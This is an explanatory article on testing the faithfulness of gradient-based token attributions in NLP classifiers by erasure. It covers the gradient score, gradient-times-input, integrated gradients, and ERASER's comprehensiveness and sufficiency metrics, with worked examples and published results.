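# Erasure-based faithfulness tests of gradient token attributions in NLP

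## Gradient scores for tokens and the idea of testing them by erasure

A neural network that classifies text outputs a label and a probability, but no explanation of how it reached them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) therefore compute token attributions, which are scores meant to show how much each piece of the input text mattered to the output. Gradient methods compute these scores from derivatives, which are also used to train the network, so the scores take little computation. An erasure test is one way to check whether the scores are right. The tester deletes or masks the highest-scoring pieces, runs the model again on the remaining text and measures how much the output changes.

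The text is split into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A network cannot do arithmetic on a word, so it first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector of numbers, the token's embedding. Everything after the lookup is a continuous function of those vectors, which makes it possible to take derivatives. The last step of a classifier turns one raw score per class, the logit, into class probabilities that sum to one. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the embeddings of the $n$ tokens in a text, $x$ the whole sequence, and $f(x)$ the model's output for one class, usually the class it predicted. That output can be the probability or the logit, and the choice matters.

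### Three scores from one derivative

The derivative of $f$ with respect to the embedding of token $i$, written $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$, is a vector with as many entries as the embedding. Each entry gives the rate at which the output changes when the matching entry of $x_i$ increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass through the network computes these vectors for all tokens. A reader wants one number per token rather than several hundred, so each vector must be reduced to a scalar. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) calls the rule for doing so a composition scheme.

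Taking the length of the vector gives what this text calls the gradient score:

$$s_i^{\text{grad}} = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

A length is never negative, so this score carries no information about whether the token spoke for the class or against it. The alternative is a signed sum. Multiply the gradient elementwise by the token's own embedding, add up the products, and the result is gradient-times-input:

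$$s_i^{\text{G}\times\text{I}} = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The multiplication can look arbitrary. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, arrived at it by a route that makes it less so. Looking up an embedding amounts to multiplying the embedding table by a vector with a single 1, at the word's place in the vocabulary, and 0 everywhere else. Differentiate with respect to that 1, and the chain rule returns exactly the dot product of gradient and embedding. The score is therefore the slope of the output along a dial that fades the word in from absent (0) to present (1). (Denil and his co-authors differentiated a loss and not a class output, and they then threw the sign away.)

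Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient over many inputs. It needs a reference input $b$, an uninformative input from which to start; the literature often calls it the baseline. The method walks in a straight line from $b$ to $x$, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

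$$s_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a reference of all-zero embeddings. They conceded that no sentence has such embeddings, but training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is a natural limit for unimportance. A sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. They found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed between 100 and 1,000. The approximation can be checked against a property called completeness, which requires the IG scores of all tokens to add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the difference in output between the text and the reference.

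These three formulas measure two different quantities. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes, from saliency, which is the marginal effect of the word that is actually there. The gradient score measures sensitivity, while gradient-times-input and IG measure saliency. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with money. In their example, capital in ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final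 capital and the second for only 10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by saliency, and both rankings are correct.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the erasure premise

Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. For a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than another player, the model predicted a yes/no answer, and the attribution marked "charles" as a trigger. No person would give the name as a reason, but the model may well have relied on it if the training questions containing that name happened to be yes/no questions.

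Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. They think the dangerous combination is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, because a judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a program rates a defendant as likely to reoffend is worse off than a judge with no account. They also argue that people cannot grade faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Comparing an attribution with words that annotators have highlighted has the same defect. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a benchmark of NLP datasets with human-marked evidence, that such agreement does not establish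 that the model relied on the highlighted words.

Erasure tests an attribution by intervening on the model's input. An attribution ranks tokens by how much they mattered to the output, and erasure tests assume that removing the tokens that mattered most should change the output more than removing the same number of tokens at random. A drop in the classifier's probability proves little without this random comparison, because removing a fifth of the words from a review will usually change the probability somewhat, whichever words they are.

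Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) described an early version of the method for text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased one word at a time and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood that the model assigned to the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the model did better without them. For example, their best recurrent network did better on the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" when "skip" was erased. An unsigned score cannot represent this. Jacovi and Goldberg later objected to using correct (gold) labels in faithfulness tests, because a faithful explanation should account for a model's mistakes just as well as its successes. DeYoung and colleagues accordingly track the probability of whichever class the model predicted.

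Erasing each token in turn already gives every token a score, but gradients are useful partly because they take less computation. Bastings and Filippova count $n+1$ forward passes for one-at-a-time erasure, or 501 for a text of 500 tokens. The gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and IG takes a number of passes that does not depend on the length of the text. One-at-a-time erasure also covers only single tokens, so finding which ten tokens matter most as a group would mean trying every group of ten. Gradient scores can be seen as a quick prediction of what erasure would show, and the test compares that prediction with the result.

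The premise makes two assumptions. The first is that erasing tokens only removes information from the text. But the erased text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. The second is that tokens contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and say that they do not necessarily endorse it. Writing out the forecast shows how much it depends on this assumption.

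### Why a gradient estimates the effect of erasure

Let $x_{i \leftarrow b}$ be the input in which some vector $b$ stands in place of $x_i$, while all other embeddings stay as they were. Taylor's theorem approximates the output at this new point from the value and slope at the old one:

$$f(x_{i \leftarrow b}) \approx f(x) + \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot (b - x_i)$$

The gradients of the other tokens do not appear, because those tokens have not moved. Rearranging gives the drop that erasure causes:

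$$f(x) - f(x_{i \leftarrow b}) \approx \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot (x_i - b)$$

If $b$ is the zero vector, the right-hand side is gradient-times-input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this method as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input is set to zero. If the tester instead replaces the token's embedding with that of a mask token, the estimate becomes the gradient dotted with the difference between the two embeddings, which can rank the tokens differently. Deleting the token fits the formula even less well, because it shifts every later token one place to the left, and no single vector $b$ reproduces that.

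For a linear model, the approximation is exact. Let $f(x) = c + \sum_i w_i \cdot x_i$. The gradient for token $i$ is $w_i$ at every input, and replacing $x_i$ with $b$ lowers the output by $w_i \cdot (x_i - b)$. Replacing several tokens lowers it by the sum of their individual drops. If the reference $b$ is zero, gradient-times-input, IG and one-at-a-time erasure give identical scores.

The gradient score, which is the length of a token's gradient, does not necessarily predict the effect of erasing the token, even in a linear model. Suppose two tokens have two-dimensional embeddings. Token A has gradient $(3, -4)$ and embedding $(4, 3)$, and token B has gradient $(1, 0)$ and embedding $(2, 0)$. The gradient lengths are 5 and 1, so A ranks first. But setting A to zero changes the output by $12 - 12 = 0$, while setting B to zero lowers it by 2. The length of a gradient is the largest first-order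 change that a step of length one could produce in any direction. Erasure takes a step of a particular length in a particular direction, and the output may hardly change in that direction. The norm therefore gives only an upper bound on the drop, which to first order cannot exceed the gradient's length times the length of $x_i - b$. Norms may still rank tokens well in practice, but no derivation guarantees this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

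Real networks are not linear, and the step from a word's embedding to zero is not small. The first term that the linear forecast omits depends on curvature. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), which expands from the erased input rather than the original, writes the drop for a single feature to second order as $f' \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2} f'' \Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the change. The omitted terms can be much larger than the forecast itself. For example, a two-class model's logit might be a sum over words that equals 5, with one word contributing 6. Removing that word lowers the logit to $-1$ and the probability from 0.993 to 0.269, a drop of 0.72. Gradient-times-input computed on the probability forecasts a drop of only 0.04, because the sigmoid is almost flat where the probability is near 1. Computed on the logit, it forecasts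 the drop of 6 exactly. The flattening shrinks every token's score by the same factor here, so the ranking is unchanged even though the sizes are badly off.

The forecast can also be accurate. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested it directly in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by shrinking the internal vector of one token at one layer by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and comparing the fall in the log-likelihood of the model's answer with $\varepsilon$ times the gradient term. Over eight chains of reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median fall was within about 10 per cent of the forecast overall. Eight chains are few, a median hides the spread, and the figure covers only the quarter of token-and-layer pairs where full removal had the largest effect. The experiment also did not remove any token from the text. The result is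 still decent evidence that the linear term has predictive value in a modern network. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) relies on the same link for the tokens of a prompt. It gives each token a weight that runs from fully active to fully suppressed, and uses a Taylor expansion around the intact prompt to estimate the effect of suppressing each one.

### Saturation and redundancy

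A two-token example shows the forecast failing completely. It goes back to Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, who drew it as a tiny network. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

with the input at $(1, 1)$ and the reference at $(0, 0)$. One can think of two words of praise in a short review, either of which is enough to make the classifier certain.

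At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, which is past the point where the output stops growing. A small change to either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0, and so are the gradient score and gradient-times-input. Erasing either token alone lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output at 1, but erasing both lowers the output to 0. The two tokens together account for the whole output, but every score based on the gradient at the input, or on erasing one token at a time, is zero.

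IG instead gives each token a score of 0.5. Its path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to each input is 1 when $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 when it is above, so it averages 0.5 along the path. Each input moves a distance of 1, and multiplying that by the average gives the score. The two scores sum to 1, the full drop in output, as completeness requires.

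This example has two separate problems, saturation and redundancy. The output is saturated because it has levelled off, so its slope at the input no longer reflects how it got there. The tokens are redundant because each can make up for the other's absence. Saturation can also occur with a single token, and then erasure detects the token's contribution even though the gradient misses it. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$ (they write it in another form), where the gradient is 0 but erasing $x$ reduces the output from 1 to 0. They also discuss the opposite of redundancy, using $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, where the output depends on both inputs being present. The table compares the three examples, with zero as the reference throughout.

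| Function and input | Gradient-times-input | Drop from erasing each token alone | Drop from erasing all tokens | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $\min(1, x)$ at $2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

The last row is a reason for caution about IG, which gives the second token a score of 0 even though erasing that token alone reduces the output to 0. The score is 0 because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight path, so it alone sets the minimum. Another method, from the theory of cost sharing, averages over the orders in which tokens could be added and would split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

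The columns differ in where each method evaluates the derivative. Ancona and colleagues point out that the drop from erasing one feature exactly equals the feature's value times the average derivative as that feature alone moves between zero and its actual value. Gradient-times-input replaces this average with the derivative at the actual input. IG also averages the derivative, but over a path on which all features move together. In the redundant example, the function is flat along the path for $x_1$ alone, from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, but rises along the first half of IG's diagonal path.

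Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed gradient magnitudes for a small recurrent network on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Nearly all the magnitude fell on the second clause. But the network labelled the full sentence very negative and the second clause alone confidently positive, so it had plainly used the low-scoring first clause. They suspected that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for strongly nonlinear cases. One sentence and one old architecture are little evidence of how often gradient scores mislead in this way, but the example shows the erasure test in its simplest form, where removing half the text changes the prediction.

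No list of single scores can avoid the difficulty entirely. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which holds when, for every set of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the drop in the model's output from removing the whole set. One-at-a-time erasure satisfies this by construction for sets of one, and IG satisfies it for the set of all features. They prove that none of the methods they study satisfies it for every set size unless the model behaves linearly. They therefore measured how closely each method comes to satisfying it, by drawing a hundred random sets of each size per input and correlating the summed scores with the actual drops. With a very shallow network on IMDB film reviews, the correlation was at its maximum for almost all set sizes and all the methods agreed, because each word contributed more or less independently of its neighbours. With deeper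 models, the scores from one-at-a-time erasure became less accurate as the sets grew.

The same paper gives an example with an image of a handwritten zero. Removing pixels in the order given by one-at-a-time erasure changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the IG order had the larger effect. An erasure test that stops after a few tokens can thus favour a different attribution from one that removes half the text, even for the same model. A metric that averages over several erasure levels, such as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), combines the two results in proportions that depend on the levels the tester picked.

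## Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

Erasure tests for text derive from a test for images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) graded heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its importance to a network's decision. They destroyed the regions with the highest scores and measured how the classifier's output changed.

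They sorted the regions of an image by score, replaced the top region with random pixel values and recorded the network's output for the class it had originally predicted. Then they replaced the next region as well, and so on for $L$ steps, an order they called most relevant first. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the area over the perturbation curve is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

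where the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. The step $k=0$ always contributes zero, because nothing is missing yet. On a plot of the output against the number of erased regions, the sum corresponds to the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the original output. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, which makes this area large.

Samek et al. ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7 per cent of each image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored best on all three. It passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs so that the total stays the same. Gradients did worse, and on the SUN397 collection they fell below a random ordering, although gradients from the same classifier beat random, at least in the early steps, on images from the collection used to train it. Samek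 et al. suggested that the SUN397 images lie outside the region of input space where training had shaped the classifier's function, so its gradients there carry little information.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) extended the test to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, and they deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero. They compared LRP with the squared length of the gradient, which ranks words in the same order as the gradient score. On posts that the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell faster when they deleted words in gradient order than in random order, and faster still in LRP order.

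They also ran the test in reverse on posts that the network had misclassified, scoring words for the true topic and deleting the lowest-scoring words first. With LRP, whose scores are signed, accuracy rose because the lowest-scoring words were evidence against the true topic. With the gradient order, the deleted words had less influence than randomly chosen words, as one would expect of an unsigned score. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) repeated the deletion experiments with three networks.

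### Deletion, insertion and the order of erasure

Both text experiments tracked accuracy, which changes only when a prediction flips. A classifier whose confidence in the right topic drops from 99 to 55 per cent still counts as correct. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a paper on image classifiers, instead tracked the probability of the class and gave the curves the names that later work adopted. Its deletion metric is the area under the probability curve as pixels are removed, most important first, so a low value is good. Its insertion metric is the area under the curve as pixels are added to an uninformative image in the same order, so a high value is good.

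The deletion metric and AOPC rank attributions of a given text identically when they use the same steps. AOPC equals the original output minus the average height of the deletion curve, and the original output is the same for every attribution of that text. A lower deletion score therefore means a higher AOPC, and both count as better.

Samek and colleagues also defined the opposite order, least relevant first, which starts from the full input and removes the lowest-scoring parts first. The output should then stay near its original value and fall only at the end.

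| Curve | Starting point | Each step | Shape for a good attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (most relevant first) | Full text | Erase the highest-scoring token left | Falls early |
| Least relevant first | Full text | Erase the lowest-scoring token left | Falls late |
| Insertion | Empty text | Add the highest-scoring token not yet present | Rises early |

For text, the insertion curve is usually just the least-relevant-first deletion curve in reverse. Keeping the top three of ten tokens produces the same text as erasing the bottom seven, provided that the tester treats missing tokens the same way in both cases. For images, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to a constant colour but inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image. They used the blurred copy because a classifier can classify an oval patch on a blank canvas as a balloon.

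Deletion and insertion curves are less closely related. A deletion curve first tests the model on nearly complete inputs, whereas an insertion curve first tests it on nearly empty ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion for this reason, and reports that sharply concentrated heatmaps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) also recommends deletion and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores.

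The order of removal can also change which method scores best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), a plain edge detector was among the best methods when the least relevant parts of the image were removed first. An edge detector traces outlines without using the network, so its good score cannot be a sign of faithfulness. All three of these findings concern images, and outlines have no obvious counterpart in text, but the difference between nearly full and nearly empty inputs applies there too.

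### ERASER's two metrics

DeYoung and colleagues combined the two directions in the ERASER benchmark as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They took both names from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which concerns a different kind of system, in which one network selects a snippet of the text, called a rationale, and a second network predicts the label from the snippet alone. A rationale is sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the full text does. It is comprehensive if the remaining words predict the label much less well.

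The paper explains why sufficiency is not enough in such a system. Suppose the selecting network picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The second network can then learn to infer the label from the word's position, whatever the word is. The rationale is short and sufficient, but it doesn't explain why the text is negative or positive. Comprehensiveness detects this problem because all the real evidence is still in the discarded text.

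ERASER turns these conditions into subtractions that a tester can carry out on one finished classifier. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text $x$, and let $r_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}_k = p(x) - p(r_k)$$

where $x \setminus r_k$ is the text without those tokens. The class stays fixed throughout, even if the erased text would receive a different label. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the prediction should suffer when the important tokens go. Sufficiency should be low, because the important tokens alone should nearly reproduce the prediction. The name is confusing, since a low number means that the tokens are more sufficient.

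The tester has to choose $k$. In the simpler of ERASER's two variants, $k$ is the average length of the rationales that people marked in the dataset. The result is easy to interpret as the change in the prediction when the tester removes as many tokens as a person would have highlighted. But the length depends heavily on the dataset and on the instructions to annotators. In the training data, rationales cover 27.3 per cent of the text in e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and 1.34 per cent in Evidence Inference, a set of clinical trial reports. In the validation data for film reviews, annotators originally marked 7.45 per cent of the text, but the share was 19.1 per cent on a subset where DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence. Many datasets have no human rationales, so $k$ cannot be set this way for them.

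The other variant follows Samek and colleagues and averages over several levels. ERASER uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. The tester runs the classifier on the full text, erases the top 1 per cent, runs the same classifier again, subtracts, and repeats this for the other four levels. For a set of levels $\mathcal{B}$, the formula is

$$\text{AOPC comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \big( p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k) \big)$$

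where $k$ now numbers the levels and level 0 is the full text. DeYoung and colleagues define the average for sufficiency analogously. Both metrics together take 11 runs of the classifier per text, one on the full text and five for each metric. The classifier never changes, which distinguishes this test from ROAR, a procedure that retrains the model after erasure.

Because of level 0, the sum has five terms that can differ from zero but a divisor of six. By this formula, comprehensiveness is five-sixths of the mean drop over the actual erasures. The factor is the same for every attribution, so it cannot change a ranking, but it does matter to anyone who compares numbers across papers, because the definitions vary:

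- *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages over 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and drops the 1 per cent level.
- Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, erase one more token at every step until the text is empty, and include the step with nothing erased.
- Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, also go through the whole text but leave that step out. They compute sufficiency by erasing the least important tokens first, and they rescale AOPC to the range of scores that each model and text permit.

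In short texts, a low percentage can also amount to less than one token. An e-SNLI example has 16 tokens on average, so its top 1 per cent is 0.16 tokens and its top 5 per cent is 0.8. Depending on how the tester rounds, these levels erase nothing or the same single token. In an Evidence Inference report of about 4,760 tokens, the top 1 per cent is 48 tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the review "dull plot but superb acting" a probability of 0.90 for the positive class. Attribution A ranks the tokens "superb", "acting", "but", and attribution B ranks them "but", "superb", "acting". ERASER's percentages don't suit a five-token review, so the test erases one, two and three tokens instead.

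| Tokens erased | Text left by A | Probability | Drop | Text left by B | Probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dull plot but superb acting | 0.90 | 0 | dull plot but superb acting | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | dull plot but acting | 0.30 | 0.60 | dull plot superb acting | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | dull plot but | 0.25 | 0.65 | dull plot acting | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | dull plot | 0.20 | 0.70 | dull plot | 0.20 | 0.70 |

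The mean drop over the three erasures is $(0.60 + 0.65 + 0.70)/3 = 0.65$ for A and $(0.05 + 0.55 + 0.70)/3 = 0.43$ for B. ERASER's formula divides the same sums by four, which gives 0.49 and 0.33, so A scores higher under both calculations.

The comparison depends on how many words are erased. Both attributions have the same top three words, so a test with $k$ fixed at 3 would give them equal scores. With $k = 1$ the scores would be 0.60 and 0.05. Averaging over values of $k$ rewards A for ranking "superb" first, which is the main argument for AOPC over a single cut-off.

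For sufficiency, the tester keeps only the top tokens. A's top token, "superb", gives a probability of 0.88 by itself, and "superb acting" gives 0.92, so A's sufficiency values are $0.90 - 0.88 = 0.02$ and $0.90 - 0.92 = -0.02$. B's top token, "but", gives 0.50, and its top two, "but" and "superb", give 0.80, so its values are 0.40 and 0.10. Averaged over these two levels, A scores 0 and B scores 0.25. Lower is better, so A again has the better score.

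The value of $-0.02$ means that the classifier is more confident about "superb acting" than about the whole review, because the discarded words "dull plot but" had together lowered the probability. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means that the classifier became more confident after losing the tokens that supposedly mattered most. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive if those tokens were the reason for the prediction.

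Both metrics thus favour attributions that rank evidence for the predicted class at the top and evidence against it at the bottom. The classifier in the example used "dull", so an attribution that measures influence in either direction could reasonably rank it near the top. But erasing "dull" would presumably raise the probability of the positive class, and keeping only "dull" would presumably make that probability low, so this attribution would score badly on both metrics. The unsigned gradient score can incur this penalty, while gradient-times-input and IG can avoid it by giving "dull" a negative score.

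### What ERASER found

DeYoung and colleagues applied the metrics to token scores from simple gradients, attention and LIME, and to random scores, averaged over ten runs, for comparison. Attention scores are the weights with which the classifier combines its representations of the tokens into a single vector. LIME runs the classifier on many perturbed copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. For five of the seven datasets, the classifier was a recurrent network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. The other two, Evidence Inference and BoolQ (a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages), contain documents too long for BERT, so the recurrent network received older, fixed word embeddings instead.

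Each cell below gives AOPC comprehensiveness (higher is better) and then AOPC sufficiency (lower is better).

| Dataset | Gradients | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.046 / −0.138 | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movies | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
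| FEVER | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

Gradients beat random on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets. The margin was considerable on some datasets, such as the film reviews in Movies (0.142 against 0.058), and slight on others, such as the claim-checking dataset FEVER (0.059 against 0.034). Their record on sufficiency was much weaker. They clearly beat random on Movies and Evidence Inference, barely beat it on MultiRC and e-SNLI (0.472 against 0.487), and did slightly worse than random on BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E. These results are good evidence that the gradients located tokens whose removal hurts the prediction, but poor evidence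 that those tokens could support the prediction alone.

The e-SNLI sufficiency scores are poor for every method, probably partly because the texts are short. At the 10 per cent level, the classifier is given only one or two words of a sentence pair to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, which is hard however the tokens are ranked.

LIME had the best scores on both metrics in six of the seven datasets, often by a wide margin. Some of its lead may come from its resemblance to the test, since both LIME and the metrics use the classifier's outputs on altered texts. The exception was Evidence Inference, where gradients scored best on both metrics. But the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was only 0.429 on that dataset, and even random token scores had negative sufficiency, meaning that the classifier was on average slightly more confident after most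 of the report was removed. DeYoung and colleagues remark that differences between methods tend to be marginal when the underlying model performs poorly.

The benchmark also shows that faithfulness scores can differ greatly from human judgement. On Evidence Inference, attention agreed with the human annotations far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), but erasing its top tokens had no effect on the prediction. On Movies, LIME was the most faithful method by both erasure metrics, but it agreed with the human annotations only slightly better than random scores did (0.280 against 0.259).

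ERASER did not test IG or gradient-times-input, so its gradient results, which come from 2019 classifiers, do not show whether multiplying by the input or averaging along a path would have helped. Zhou and Shah ran a small comparison that includes IG, using a classifier based on the later model RoBERTa and film-review sentences averaging 19 words. The gradient score had a comprehensiveness of 0.327 and a sufficiency of 0.108, IG had 0.525 and 0.044, and random scores had 0.218 and 0.212. On this one model, IG was clearly better than the gradient score on both metrics but worse than LIME, which had 0.682 and 0.033.

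### Why the two metrics can disagree

In the ERASER results, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets but worse on sufficiency in five of them. The two metrics therefore rank the methods in opposite order on those five datasets.

Redundancy alone can make comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank two attributions in opposite orders. Imagine a classifier whose output for a review is 0.5 if the text contains at least one of "superb" and "brilliant", plus 0.3 if it contains "moving". A review with all three words gets 0.8. Attribution P ranks "superb" first, and attribution Q ranks "moving" first. Erasing "superb" changes nothing, because "brilliant" is still there, while erasing "moving" lowers the output by 0.3, so Q has the better comprehensiveness. Keeping only "superb" gives an output of 0.5, a drop of 0.3, while keeping only "moving" gives 0.3, a drop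 of 0.5, so P has the better sufficiency. Both attributions rank first a word that the classifier uses. The metrics disagree because comprehensiveness measures the drop when the top token is removed from the full text, and sufficiency measures the drop when only that token is kept.

The choice of erasure levels widens the gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. ERASER never goes beyond 50 per cent, so comprehensiveness is always measured on texts with at least half their tokens, and sufficiency on texts with at most about half. On Movies, random scores have a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, because removing a few random words from a long review changes the prediction little, while keeping only a few changes it a lot. If the test covers every level from the full text to the empty one, the two values must agree on average for random scores, because keeping random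 tokens and erasing random tokens both leave a random subset of the text. Zhou and Shah used all levels and got nearly equal values for random scores, 0.218 and 0.212.

When every level is included, sufficiency also equals the area over the least-relevant-first curve, apart from small differences in the divisor. Zhou and Shah subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get a single score per attribution. With all levels included, this score is the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, which Samek and colleagues had already proposed for images. The two metrics can still disagree. In Zhou and Shah's results, IG has better comprehensiveness than one-at-a-time erasure (0.525 against 0.509) but worse sufficiency (0.044 against 0.040), and the combined score puts IG ahead only because the comprehensiveness gap is larger.

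*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) applied ERASER's levels to classifiers that judge whether one English sentence follows from another. It averaged results over two multilingual models with three training runs each. For attributions of the top predicted class, the gradient score tied for the best comprehensiveness, at 0.316. A variant of gradient-times-input that takes the length of the elementwise product instead of summing it had the best sufficiency, at 0.248. The usual signed version did worse than the gradient score on both metrics, with comprehensiveness of 0.295 and sufficiency of 0.281. The paper averaged the product for this version rather than summing it, which does not change the token ranking. IG did not win on either metric.

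In Zaman and Belinkov's results, the method whose rankings on comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ most uses no gradients. It scores each token by the size of its activations in one layer, without reference to the predicted class. Out of thirteen methods, it came fourth on comprehensiveness and last on sufficiency. However, the gaps between methods are small, with all thirteen comprehensiveness scores between 0.278 and 0.316. Zaman and Belinkov also give no score for a random ordering, so readers cannot tell from these results how much better than chance any method was.

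## Whether the erasure metrics measure reliably

Gaps as small as those in Zaman and Belinkov's results are meaningful only if the metric is reliable, and a metric can fail for reasons unrelated to the attributions. The same score may mean different things for different models. The metric may fail to separate a real attribution from random numbers. A high score may also be so easy to obtain by optimization that it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

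### Scores from different models

An attribution method that gets a comprehensiveness of 0.25 on one classifier and 0.40 on another doesn't necessarily explain the second more faithfully. Edin and colleagues show that this is because the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could reach differ from model to model and from text to text. They demonstrate the problem with four toy models, each with four inputs that are either present (1) or erased (0). Every model outputs 1 when all four inputs are present.

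| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4 = 0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

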